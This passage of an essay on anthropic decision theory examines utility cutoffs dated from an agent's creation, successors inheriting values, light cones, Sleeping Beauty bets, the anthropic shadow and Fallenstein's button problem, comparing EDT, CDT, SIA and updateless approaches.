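| Program first runs (time 10) | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Engineers last change the code (time 11) | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Present decision begins (time 12) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The agent pays when it is comparing 8.9 with 0.1 and refuses when it is comparing −1 with 0. The start of a person's existence can also be dated in different ways. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the prediction is based on the player's DNA, Cooper and colleagues have the predictor read the DNA at birth, but it could have been read about nine months earlier.

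A cutoff at time 4 excludes very little. A predictor that reads the finished design can act only after the design exists, so anything it supplies comes after the cutoff and the agent values it. The agent would ignore a gift only if the forecast behind it were based on something earlier, such as the engineers' plans.

If we date the agent from its last change, we have to decide what counts as a change. *Understanding Trust* uses a formal model in which memory is part of what the agent observes, so learning something leaves the agent's policy the same, and only self-modification alters it. By that standard, the patch is a change but a new memory is not. But some programs learn by adjusting the same parameters that determine how they choose. If every adjustment counts, the last change is always a moment ago, and the cutoff is almost the same as the start of the present decision.

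That cutoff moves each time the agent makes a decision, so the agent's earlier and later preferences conflict. At time 10 it still values meals that people will eat between 11 and 12, so it wants to pay for them at time 12. At time 12 the meals are in the past, so it refuses. *Understanding Trust* calls an agent at the time of a single decision an "agent-moment", and says that one agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. The agent-moment at time 10 does not trust the one at time 12, because it would prefer to modify it so that it pays.

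Some defenders of updating may still find it hard to explain why the cutoff should be any earlier. In an addendum to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", the view that judgments of rationality should treat the stages of one agent's life much as they treat separate agents. The view concerns rationality, not values, so it permits an agent to value everything since time 10. But if the stage that chooses at time 12 has no obligations to earlier stages, the moment when the first stage began has no obvious importance for it.

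### Simulations, restarts and switches

A predictor can change the date the agent's program first runs, even though this looks like the most natural of the four dates. If the predictor makes its forecast at time 5 by running the program, the program first runs at time 5. The gift comes just afterwards, so the agent values it and pays.

This differs from the exception for agents that may be simulations, because here the agent can be certain that it is the machine the engineers switched on at time 10. The simulation matters only because it moves the cutoff earlier. If the agent assigns probability s to such a run having taken place, whatever it chooses, paying is better than refusing by 9.8s − 1, so it pays when s is above about 0.102. If an agent should identify with a forecast even when nobody simulates it, as Cooper and colleagues suggest, every forecast moves the cutoff earlier, so no gift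 that follows a forecast can fall before the cutoff.

One could answer that the agent is this particular run of the program and that the simulation was a different run. The agent's existence then starts at time 10 again, but we need to say when one run ends and another begins. Engineers might pause the program for a year, move it to another machine, or restore it from a backup after a crash. If a restart creates a new agent, a power cut is enough to make the program stop caring about everything that happened before the restart.

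Naming an event may be easier than defining an agent's identity, as Armstrong argued in the discussion of *Acausal trade barriers*. An event such as "the first time current flows through this switch" has a date that anyone with a clock can check, whatever they think about identity. If the engineers briefly pressed the switch at time 9 as a test, they must say which press they mean, but they can choose either. Naming an event works only if somebody writes that event into the agent. An agent that values whatever happens after "my creation" still has to work out what the phrase refers to.

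### A fixed date or "my creation"

The phrase "my creation" is indexical, meaning that the time it refers to depends on which agent uses it. For a single agent created at time 10, utility that starts at "my creation" is the same as utility that starts at time 10. They differ if that agent later builds another one, because "my creation" then refers to a later time for the new agent.

Suppose an agent that engineers built at time 10 builds a successor at time 20. At time 15 a predictor supplies 5 units, which people use at once, if it forecasts that the successor will give up 1 unit at time 25. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Both the gift and the cost come after time 10, so the first agent values the outcomes as follows:

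Successor pays: 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95

Successor refuses: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05

The first agent wants the successor to pay. But if the first agent copies its values into the successor word for word, including "my creation", the successor's utility starts at time 20. Paying is then worth −1 to the successor and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses. The first agent can expect to gain 3.9 units by replacing "my creation" with "time 10".

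The right date may not be enough, because a successor that follows EDT will still refuse to pay if it reads a reliable record of time 15. The first agent would also have to bind it to pay or make it updateless.

The time at which the first agent settles the design also matters. Before time 15, its decision can influence the forecast, so even a CDT agent has a reason to build a successor that pays. At time 20, a CDT agent regards the gift as fixed and counts only the loss of 1 unit. At that time, an EDT agent still has a reason to write in its own date, but only if it hasn't found out whether the gift arrived.

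A successor with "time 10" in its values has the same reason to pass that date on to any agent it builds, and so do all its descendants. According to Arbital, the descendants of a CDT agent inherit their special moment in the same way. In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, a reader mentions a related case in which a selfish agent writes an AI that cares about that agent instead of about the AI itself. In both cases the maker replaces an indexical with a fixed reference to what the indexical meant when the maker used it.

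In an exchange with DiGiovanni, Wei Dai argued that if agents fix their priors when they first modify themselves, most agent-moments in the universe will descend from agents that stopped updating long ago. Dai found it strange that updating on one's existence could be correct when almost nobody would be doing it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents had predecessors who bound them, whereas he had none, so it is unsurprising that different choices are best for him. The reply works equally well for cutoffs, but it implies that the date of an agent's own creation matters only if its makers did not give it a different cutoff date.

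Another reader objected to binding later selves at all, because a later self knows more and few adults would want their ten-year-old selves to have had such power over them. This is a good reason not to fix a successor's opinions, but a weaker reason not to fix the date it counts as its beginning, because nothing it learns about the world would show that meals at time 15 were worthless.

### Distant events

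Even if the agent was created at an exact time, it can be ambiguous whether a distant event came before that. In Newtonian physics, every event comes before, after or at the same time as the agent's creation. In special relativity, the order of two distant events can depend on the frame of reference, the system that an observer in steady motion uses to assign times and places to events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001) gives an example from the physicist Roger Penrose. Alice and Bob pass each other on Earth, each walking at 4 kilometres an hour, Alice towards the Andromeda galaxy and Bob away from it. In Alice's frame, their meeting is simultaneous with events on Andromeda about 5¾ days later than those it is simultaneous with in Bob's. If engineers switch on an agent as Alice and Bob meet, a gift on Andromeda in the middle of that period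 comes before the agent's creation in Alice's frame and after it in Bob's.

All observers agree, however, about what light can reach. An event's past light cone contains everything from which a signal no faster than light could have reached it, and its future light cone contains everything such a signal could reach from it. Events outside both cones can neither influence the event nor be influenced by it, and these are the ones whose order relative to it depends on the frame.

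An agent's utility could therefore exclude only events in the past light cone of its creation, or include only events in the future light cone. Suppose engineers build the agent on Earth in year 0, and a predictor works at a station 50 light years away. The engineers broadcast the design in year −120, so the station receives it in year −70. The table shows whether the agent counts a gift that people use at the station in various years, measured in the shared rest frame of Earth and the station.

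| Year of the gift | Drop only the past light cone | Start at year 0 in Earth's frame | Keep only the future light cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| −10 | Counts | Ignores | Ignores |
| +10 | Counts | Counts | Ignores |
| +60 | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The first cutoff ignores events at the station up to year −50, and the last ignores everything there before year +50. Whether an event there in the century between those dates comes before or after the agent's creation depends on the frame of reference. For someone travelling from Earth towards the station at more than a fifth of the speed of light, even the gift in year +10 comes before the agent's creation. An EDT agent that hasn't learned whether the predictor made the gift will give up 1 unit for 10 in every case where the table shows that it counts those 10 units.

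On Earth the problem is negligible, since light could cross the planet's diameter in about 0.04 seconds. It matters most for agents in regions too far apart ever to interact. If each agent stops caring only about its past light cone, they still value what happens in each other's region and can trade acausally, but if each cares only about its future light cone, neither cares what the other does.

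The choice between the past and future light cones depends on why the agent has a cutoff. If it disregards the past because it could already have learned what happened, it should disregard only its past light cone, since no information from anywhere else could have reached it by the time it was created. If it disregards whatever it could never have influenced, it should care only about its future light cone.

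The philosopher Howard Stein offers another reason to choose the past light cone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that the events that have already happened, relative to a given point in space and time, are those in or on its past light cone. Dropping exactly those events comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "before". But on Stein's account no event shares its present with any other, and the philosopher Craig Callender considers that too much to give up.

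Caring only about the future light cone is similar to, but less strict than, the restriction Arbital describes for a CDT agent's successor. That successor acts as if it controlled only events that are correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. Suppose a predictor fills a store before the agent is created, and people use the contents nearby afterwards. Their use of the contents is inside the future light cone, so an agent with this cutoff values it and may pay for it. Arbital's successor won't pay, because its creation didn't affect whether the predictor filled the store.

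Light cones also complicate what an agent must tell its successor. The successor's past light cone contains all of the first agent's and more, while its future light cone is only part of the first agent's. With either cutoff, the first agent values some events that a successor using its own cutoff would ignore. To prevent this, the first agent has to specify where it was created as well as when.

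An engineer who wants a single date for the whole universe could choose a frame based on the average motion of matter. The encyclopedia notes that the scale and method of averaging would be partly arbitrary. This isn't a serious problem for the engineer, who only needs a rule for the agent to follow, though it would be for someone looking for the true present.

### Promises and lives that began earlier

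A date in any frame divides events into earlier and later ones, but some goods extend over time and can begin before the date and end after it. Suppose that at time 8 someone promises a dying friend that they will plant a garden, and the friend dies at time 9. Engineers switch the agent on at time 10. At time 12 the agent can give up 1 unit so that the person who made the promise can keep it, and keeping it is worth 3 units.

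If the value of a kept promise belongs to the time when someone keeps it, the agent counts all 3 units and helps, for a gain of 2. If it belongs to the friend's lifetime, because the friend is the one who benefits, the agent counts none of them and refuses. If the value is spread evenly from time 8 to time 12, half of it falls after the cutoff, so helping is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

The agent's act causes the person to keep the promise, with no predictor involved, so a CDT agent without a cutoff would help. A cutoff can therefore matter even in ordinary choices, if a later act can affect the value of something that began earlier.

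The value of a whole life raises the same difficulty. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that the value of a period in a life is not simply the sum of the well-being at each moment in it. Many people would agree that a life that improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse order. If they are right, the value of the order belongs to the life as a whole, and it is unclear what share of it an agent created halfway through that life should count.

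The agent could instead value the difference between the whole history and the part before its creation:

U(whole history) − U(history up to the cutoff)

When utility is a sum over times, this is the sum from the cutoff on. It also handles the promise sensibly, since the agent counts all 3 units if the promise had no value until someone kept it.

But this formula can make the agent prefer a worse past, even though the cutoff was meant to make it indifferent to the past. Suppose utility is the square root of the number of units that anyone ever enjoys, and people will enjoy 9 units after the agent's creation. If nobody enjoyed any before, the agent's value is √9 = 3. If an earlier gift had provided 16 units, the agent's value would be √25 − √16 = 1. An EDT agent would give up one of the 9 units if doing so were strong enough evidence that the predictor had withheld the gift, because 8 units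 without the gift have a value of √8 ≈ 2.83, which is more than 1.

### Copies with different birthdays

Suppose someone starts the same program in one room at time 10 and in another at time 14. A predictor supplies 10 units at time 12 if it predicts that the later copy will give up 1 unit at time 16. At time 16, someone asks each copy to give up 1 unit. Both copies follow EDT, and each values what happens from "my creation" on.

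If neither copy has seen a clock, they are in the same situation and will give the same answer, so paying costs 2 units in total. Suppose each copy thinks it is equally likely to be the earlier or the later one. This is an extra assumption, because the weak update only rules out worlds. Each copy then gives the gift half its normal weight, so paying is better than refusing by ½ × 9.8 − 2 = 2.9 units.

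If the later copy sees a clock before it answers, it learns that its cutoff is time 14 and refuses, because paying is now worth −1. Seeing the clock changes only what the copy values and gives it no evidence about whether the predictor made the gift. Similarly, in Dai's design for a selfish agent, the agent's concern narrows with each observation. The earlier copy values the gift, so it would have preferred that the later copy not look at the clock.

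If "time 10" is written into the program, both copies value the gift, and the later one pays whether or not it has seen a clock. They would also agree if "my creation" meant the first time anyone ran the program. But if the universe is infinite, as Fallenstein thinks probable, someone may have run the same program long before these engineers were born, and the cutoff would then exclude very little of the past.

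### What engineers can and cannot stipulate

Engineers can settle the date, the frame or light cone, and the treatment of restarts and copies by writing a rule into the agent, since there is no hidden fact about creation for them to get wrong. They can also write a rule for promises and lives, but that rule can be bad, because it implies something about what makes a promise worth keeping or a life good. Someone who thinks the dead friend's interests matter will not change their mind because the specification assigns those interests to time 9.

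Stipulating a cutoff doesn't explain why the agent's makers would want one. The first agent had a reason to set its successor's cutoff at the date the first agent was created. An engineer whose own utility starts at time −30 has the same reason to set the cutoff at time −30, and an engineer with no cutoff has a reason to leave it out. In the earlier-gift case, suppose the engineers value the meals and settle the design before the forecast. They would give the agent a cutoff at time 10 only if they had another reason to want it to refuse such deals, as Armstrong did when he set out to prevent acausal trade.

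## How an updated agent behaves in later anthropic problems

An agent that rules out the worlds without it when it is created may later face problems that involve copies, lost memories or predictors that determine which version of it will exist. How it handles them depends on whether it continues to update after its creation.

### Updating once and updating continually

Suppose an agent makes the weak anthropic update when its engineers switch it on, keeps the resulting probabilities as its prior, and is updateless from then on. A second agent starts the same way but keeps conditioning on whatever it learns before each choice. Both refuse to give up the unit in the coin case, because by the time anyone asks for it, each has already assigned probability zero to the world in which it doesn't exist.

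An agent that updated once and an agent that updates continually act differently in a later counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega tosses a coin a year after the agents' creation, and the coin lands tails. The agent that updated once pays because it still gives weight to the heads world, where it also exists, while the continual updater refuses to pay.

A continual updater that learns of such a game before the coin toss commits to paying. If it becomes updateless from then on, as DiGiovanni recommends in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, it becomes an agent that updates once, except that its prior is fixed when it makes the commitment rather than when it is created.

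The agent's behavior also depends on what it took into account when it fixed its prior. Suppose Omega tossed the coin before the engineers built the agent, and they would have built it however the coin landed. An agent that made only the weak update still gives heads a probability of ½ and pays, but one that also conditioned on a record of the toss before it became updateless refuses.

### When the weak update makes no difference

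Suppose the same worlds contain the agent whatever its policy, and let e be their total probability. The expected utility of a policy under the prior is then:

EU(policy) = e × (expected utility in worlds with the agent) + (1 − e) × (expected utility in worlds without it)

An updated agent uses only the first expected utility. If the second is the same for every policy, the last term adds the same amount to each, which doesn't change their order. Multiplying by e doesn't change it either, because e is positive. In this case, updated and updateless agents therefore rank the policies the same way.

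The weak update is therefore harmless if the agent's policy affects neither which worlds contain the agent nor how good the worlds without it are. The coin case fails the second condition, because the predictor's gift goes to a world without the agent. The earlier-gift case meets both conditions, so the weak update alone made no difference there.

The same test applies to later observations, except that it considers the worlds in which the agent makes the observation instead of the worlds that contain the agent. The counterfactual mugging fails the test because the agent's response to tails affects the payout if the coin lands heads.

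### Survival as evidence

Nobody could discover that a past catastrophe had permanently wiped out life on Earth, because nobody would be left to discover it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, uses "anthropic shadow" for the histories that we could not observe for this reason. Some people infer that a record of survival gives survivors little evidence about how great the danger was, since every survivor has such a record. This inference is also called the anthropic shadow.

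King argues in *Anthropically blind* that an agent would reject this inference if it could choose its policy before the danger arose. In King's example, a coin has sides marked zero and one, and is equally likely to be fair or to land on zero every time. Before each toss, the agent states the probability p of a one. A friend then receives 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) units, where x is the result, so accurate forecasts earn more. If the coin lands on one, the agent dies and the game ends.

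Suppose the agent has seen seven zeros. According to the shadow inference, it would have seen seven zeros with either coin or not be there at all, so the coins remain equally likely and p should be 25 per cent. Under ordinary conditioning, a fair coin lands on zero seven times with probability 1/128, so the probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/129 and p should be 1/258. Before the game, the agent would also choose 1/258 as its forecast for this situation. If its policy were to say 25 per cent, the friend would lose about 30 units in expectation on that toss alone.

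King generalises this by imagining that the agent still exists after death, but its only option is to do nothing. If the outcomes keep their utilities, every policy has the same value as before, so the best policy is the same. But this agent never stops existing, so it has no reason to treat survival as a special kind of evidence. The example also meets the condition for harmless updating, because a game that ends early never reaches the eighth toss, so the agent's forecast for that toss cannot affect how good that game is.

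The weak update agrees with ordinary conditioning here. It removes the worlds in which nobody remembers seven zeros, which leaves the agent with a probability of 1/258. The 25 per cent figure comes from assuming survival before comparing the two coins.

One reader suggested a game with several coins in which the agent dies only if all of them land on 1. With two coins, an agent that has seen each coin land on 1 separately knows that both are fair. It should then expect to die on the next toss with probability ¼, however long it has survived. King accepted such cases but pointed out that the reasoning would be the same if two 1s produced a diamond instead of death.

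King's argument applies only if the agent could have chosen a policy before the danger. King concedes that it does not strictly apply to the Cold War for someone born later, and worries that a hypothetical reasoner from before that person existed might not have the same prior.

Older people can partly fill this gap. Someone alive before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 could have chosen a policy in advance, and a younger person with the same prior and evidence has no reason to estimate the danger differently. The same reasoning extends back through earlier generations to the first creature able to reason. But it justifies sharing only estimates, not commitments, so the younger person can accept every probability and still see no reason to honour a bargain that would have been attractive in 1962.

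### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a ticket

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the number of times the agent chooses depends on a coin toss. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however the coin lands. If it lands tails, they also erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is.

Armstrong turns this into a decision by having someone offer Beauty a ticket each time she wakes. The ticket pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she cares about her total winnings, and the price is £x. On Sunday, a policy of buying is worth:

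½ × (−x) + ½ × 2 × (1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

The best policy is therefore to buy at any price below 2/3. The weak update leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, because Beauty wakes in both worlds. If she follows EDT, she expects to make the same choice on both days after tails, so she counts two tickets and repeats the Sunday calculation.

SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. For an EDT agent, buying is then worth:

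1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2 × (1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3

This Beauty buys at any price below 4/5. At £0.75 she expects to gain about £0.08, but on Sunday the same policy had an expected value of −£0.125. She has counted the second awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the number of tickets.

A CDT agent counts only the ticket in front of her. The table shows the price below which each agent buys.

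| | Weak update | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

CDT with the weak update is too cautious. It refuses to buy at £0.60, even though a policy of buying at that price is worth £0.10 on Sunday. The two combinations that buy below 2/3 can't be told apart by their choices, and Armstrong notes that EDT with SSA generally agrees with CDT with SIA.

Double counting is more serious when an agent can decide how many copies to make. In an example from Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* and its discussion, an agent that cares only about charity can donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of $100. It can plan, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies of itself, all with the same evidence. With SIA, its probability of winning becomes 10.01/11, or 91 per cent, so it values the ticket at $91. With the weak update, the extra copies do not make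 winning more probable, so the ticket is worth $1.

### Bets that lose either way

The philosopher Rachael Briggs used Sleeping Beauty to build a pair of bets that together lose money however the coin lands. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Briggs adds a little to each payoff so that an agent who would otherwise be indifferent will accept.

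With EDT and SIA, the second bet is worth 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × 2 × $5 = 0 before the added money, so Beauty takes both bets. If the coin lands heads, she wins $15 and loses $20. If it lands tails, she loses $15 and wins $5 twice. She is about $5 poorer either way. With EDT and the weak update, the second bet is worth −$5 and she turns it down.

DiGiovanni again replies that unless Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she never chooses a policy for both bets. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adds that it would be odd to choose an anthropic rule for its betting results. EDT does well with the weak update and CDT does well with SIA. Someone unsure which theory is right would therefore have to adjust their beliefs about the coin to match their confidence in each, even though that confidence seems to have no bearing on how the world is.

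One critic compared this to a recipe for purple paint. The red can go in before or after the blue, but adding it both times gives the wrong colour. DiGiovanni answered that a rule for belief and a rule for choice serve different purposes. That answer supports holding both rules, but an agent that cares how well its policy does overall still has a reason not to use both when it bets.

The weak update does not always protect an EDT agent either. Suppose Beauty's room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order, and she wakes in a red room. Someone sees red in every tails world but in only half the heads worlds, so the weak update raises tails to 2/3. If she expects that she would make the same choice in a blue room, she still counts two tickets and pays up to 4/5. The condition for harmless updating fails because her choice is still evidence about what she would buy in a world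 she has ruled out, where the coin landed heads and the room was blue. DiGiovanni cites a paper by Vincent Conitzer that uses irrelevant differences like this to make an EDT agent with the weak update accept a sure loss.

Agents can make the opposite mistake when they have the same evidence but might choose differently. In a case adapted from *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a coin toss determines whether one or all of ten people get red jackets. Each wearer can take a bet that wins $6 if there is one jacket and loses $1 if there are ten. If everyone takes it, the group's expected result is ½ × $6 − ½ × $10 = −$2. A wearer who makes the weak update still gives each possibility a probability of ½. If the wearer also treats the others' choices as independent, the bet seems to be worth $2.50.

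### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent doesn't have to choose between the weak update and SIA. It uses an outsider's probabilities for the worlds, takes into account that its copies will choose as it does, and picks the option that best serves its values. In Sleeping Beauty, the outsider's probability of tails is ½, and everything else depends on what Beauty values.

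If she wants the highest total for all her awakenings, she buys at any price below 2/3. If she wants the highest average, she buys only below ½, because a second winning ticket does not raise the average and buying is therefore worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x). Including other people in the average raises the price she will accept, because the second awakening then adds another winner to a larger group. That price is 4/7 with one other person and approaches 2/3 as the population grows.

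Armstrong also applies the theory to a version with no Beauty on Sunday. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people, in identical separate rooms, if it lands tails. Nobody existed before the toss to choose a policy, so Armstrong relies on the principle that a problem's origin is irrelevant if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. In support, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten her life before the experiment and someone offers to sell her those memories for long enough to make her decision. It seems she should not pay for them. Since Beauty would choose on Sunday to buy at prices below 2/3, newly created people with the same values should too.

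This conclusion is compatible with the weak update because every world contains at least one of these people. The principle causes trouble in the coin case. If the agent existed before the toss, and the engineers put it to sleep and woke it only if the coin landed one way, it would commit before going to sleep to giving up the unit. If an agent's earlier life is irrelevant, an agent that the engineers build after the toss should also give up the unit. But Armstrong argues elsewhere that such an agent has no reason to honour the bargain.

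Armstrong recommends anthropic decision theory for its practical gains and does not claim it is the ideal theory, so there is no strict contradiction. Still, anyone persuaded by the principle has a reason to reject updating at creation.

Which worlds a selfish agent cares about depends on whom she identifies with. Suppose that on tails the machine creates both Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except in name, and on heads it creates one of them at random. If Beauty cares only about the physical person she is, she gives no weight to the heads world with only Snow White. Buying at price x is then worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), so she buys below 2/3. If she identifies with whoever has her psychology, she counts both heads worlds and buys only below ½. In the first case she is using existence-weighted utility, which does no harm here.

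When agents are similar but not identical, Armstrong has them look for beliefs about their joint behaviour that come true if both agents hold them. Two identical agents who believe they will make the same choice are right, but if they believe they will make opposite choices they are wrong, because they still choose the same thing.

### What CDT can recover

An agent using CDT with SIA sets the best price for Beauty's ticket. This is an instance of a general result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. In problems where the agent's choice affects outcomes only through exact copies of the agent, the policy that is best to choose in advance is always compatible with CDT and SIA-style probabilities. That is, an agent who uses them and expects to follow the policy never expects to do better by departing from it once.

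Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and other agents whose behaviour depends less directly on the agent's policy. Their agent gives some probability to being each of these dependants, with more weight on those that respond more strongly to small changes in its policy. They prove that the best policy is compatible with CDT whenever the dependants' behaviour changes smoothly (differentiably) with the agent's policy.

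CDT can also allow other policies, including very bad ones. In one example, a prisoner named Dorothea chooses how likely she is to cooperate with her twin Theodora, whose behaviour depends on that probability. Dorothea does best by cooperating about 88 per cent of the time. But CDT also allows her never to cooperate, or to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, which is the worst policy available. At 36 per cent she is indifferent between cooperating and not cooperating, so neither looks like an improvement. The theorem shows that a CDT agent can settle on the best policy, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

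The result fails if the dependence can jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that a problem then exists whose only best policy is incompatible with CDT under any beliefs that meet two modest requirements. The agent must take seriously the possibility of being an exact copy that might exist, and give no probability to situations that cannot occur.

These theorems do not support the weak update, because they let an agent assign probability to being something whose observations differ from its own. The weak update would rule out a world that contained only such a thing.

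### The button

In the cases so far, the agent's policy did not affect which worlds contained it. Fallenstein devised a case in which it does, and the version here has a milder penalty. Omega puts an agent into suspension and wakes it in the year 2100. While it slept, humanity either survived or died out, with equal probability. Omega may then hand the agent a button whose only effect, if pressed, is to make the agent lose 1 unit.

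Omega gives the agent the button either if humanity survived and Omega forecast that the agent would press it, or if humanity died out and Omega forecast that the agent would not. The forecast is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Let survival be worth 1,000 units and extinction 0.

| | Press | Do not press |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survived | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of receiving the button | 1/2 | 1/2 |
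| Chance of survival, given the button | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Value under the prior | 499.5 | 500 |
| Value after conditioning on the button | 989 | 10 |
| Existence-weighted value | 494.5 | 5 |

Pressing the button saves nobody, and under the prior its only effect is to lose the agent 1 unit half the time. But an agent that conditions on holding the button, separately for each policy, finds that pressing is associated with survival and not pressing with extinction. Fallenstein calls this naive updating and thinks its recommendation to press is plainly wrong.

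In 1,000 separate runs of each policy, humanity survives in about 500 whether or not the agents press the button, but pressing changes which runs contain an agent with a button. Under each policy, 500 agents receive the button. When the policy is to press, about 495 of them find that humanity survived, and when it is not to press, about 495 find that humanity died out.

Existence-weighting gives the same recommendation as naive updating if it counts only the worlds where the agent holds the button. Its values are half as large, because the agent receives the button half the time under either policy. For the same reason, moving the zero point adds the same amount to both policies' values and cannot correct the mistake.

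A CDT agent does not press, because whatever probability p it gives to survival, pressing is worth 1,000p − 1 and not pressing is worth 1,000p. An agent makes the mistake only if it conditions on holding the button and also treats its choice as evidence about what has already happened.

One reader thought pressing was correct for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Another suggested asking which policy the agent would commit to before the story begins. Committing to one box leads the predictor to fill it, while committing to press only changes the circumstances in which Omega hands over the button and makes the agent lose a unit.

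### Whether updating once is enough

In Fallenstein's story, the agent existed long before Omega made its forecast. If it updated only once, at its creation, that update did not take the button into account, because the agent had not yet received it. The agent exists whether or not humanity survives and whatever Omega forecasts, so its fixed prior includes all these possibilities. It compares 499.5 with 500 and does not press the button. An agent that keeps updating does press it, unless it heard of the game early enough to commit to not pressing.

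Now suppose Omega creates the agent already holding the button, and creates nobody in the situations where it would have withheld the button. The agent's first evidence that it exists is then also its evidence about the forecast. If the agent makes the weak update separately for each policy, it compares 989 with 10 and presses. Becoming updateless immediately after that update does not help.

The agent also has no single set of updated probabilities to keep as a fixed prior, because its updated probability of survival is 0.99 if it will press and 0.01 if it will not. Updating once and then choosing a policy works only if the agent can finish updating before it considers its policy.

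### Proposed repairs

Fallenstein considered ruling out a world only if the agent would not exist there under any policy. This rule gives the right answer in the button problem. Whether or not humanity survived, and whether or not Omega's forecast is correct, the agent receives the button under some policy, so it rules out no world.

Fallenstein thought this repair was ad hoc because the result could depend on which actions one includes. Suppose, in the coin case, that the engineers will build the agent even after the wrong toss if the predictor forecasts that it would respond to the request by smashing its own casing. The agent would never do this, but it can no longer rule out the other world, because there is now a policy under which it exists there. It therefore compares 4.45 with 0.05 and pays, though it would refuse if smashing its casing were not an option.

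Wei Dai's suggestion of caring somewhat less about worlds without oneself does not help much. Suppose the agent gives a fraction w of the normal weight to worlds where it does not hold the button. Pressing is then worth 494.5 + 5w and not pressing is worth 5 + 495w, so the agent presses unless w is above about 0.999. If survival is worth more than 1,000 units, the discount has to be even smaller to stop it from pressing.

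Dai's other suggestion does give the right answer. It combines an updateless concern for other people with a self-concern that changes with observations. Humanity's survival falls under the updateless concern, so the agent cannot come to think that pressing improves it. But the agent avoids the mistake only because it doesn't update its concern for others.

Fallenstein knew of no better way to update in problems of this kind and concluded that agents should be updateless instead.

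### Whether the button refutes updating

DiGiovanni does not think such cases raise a new difficulty. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares the problem of influencing one's anthropic evidence with XOR blackmail, an older counterexample to EDT. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding money only if a disaster has happened or the recipient will pay, but not both. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, even though paying cannot affect whether the disaster happened.

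The button problem has the same structure as the blackmail problem, with survival in place of the absence of disaster. DiGiovanni accepts EDT's answer to the blackmail. If the predictor is perfect and the letter has arrived, the disaster has happened in every possibility where the agent refuses. But an agent that can commit in advance should commit to refusing. The comparison suggests that the button is an objection to EDT with updating in general, not just to updating on existence.

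In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni also argues that a strong feeling that a choice is wrong does not count directly against a theory that recommends it. The feeling is useful only for finding the reason behind it, which then has to be convincing in its own right. One possible reason not to press is that an agent should not choose an action in order to get good news. That reason may also count against cooperating with one's twin in a prisoner's dilemma, which many people think is right.

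Fallenstein's case does give a more specific reason, which is that a policy of pressing the button leaves humanity's chances unchanged and loses a unit whenever the agent presses it. This is convincing for an agent that could have considered the policy before Omega acted. But if Omega created the agent with the button already in its hand, DiGiovanni can reply that the agent never had the chance to consider the policy.
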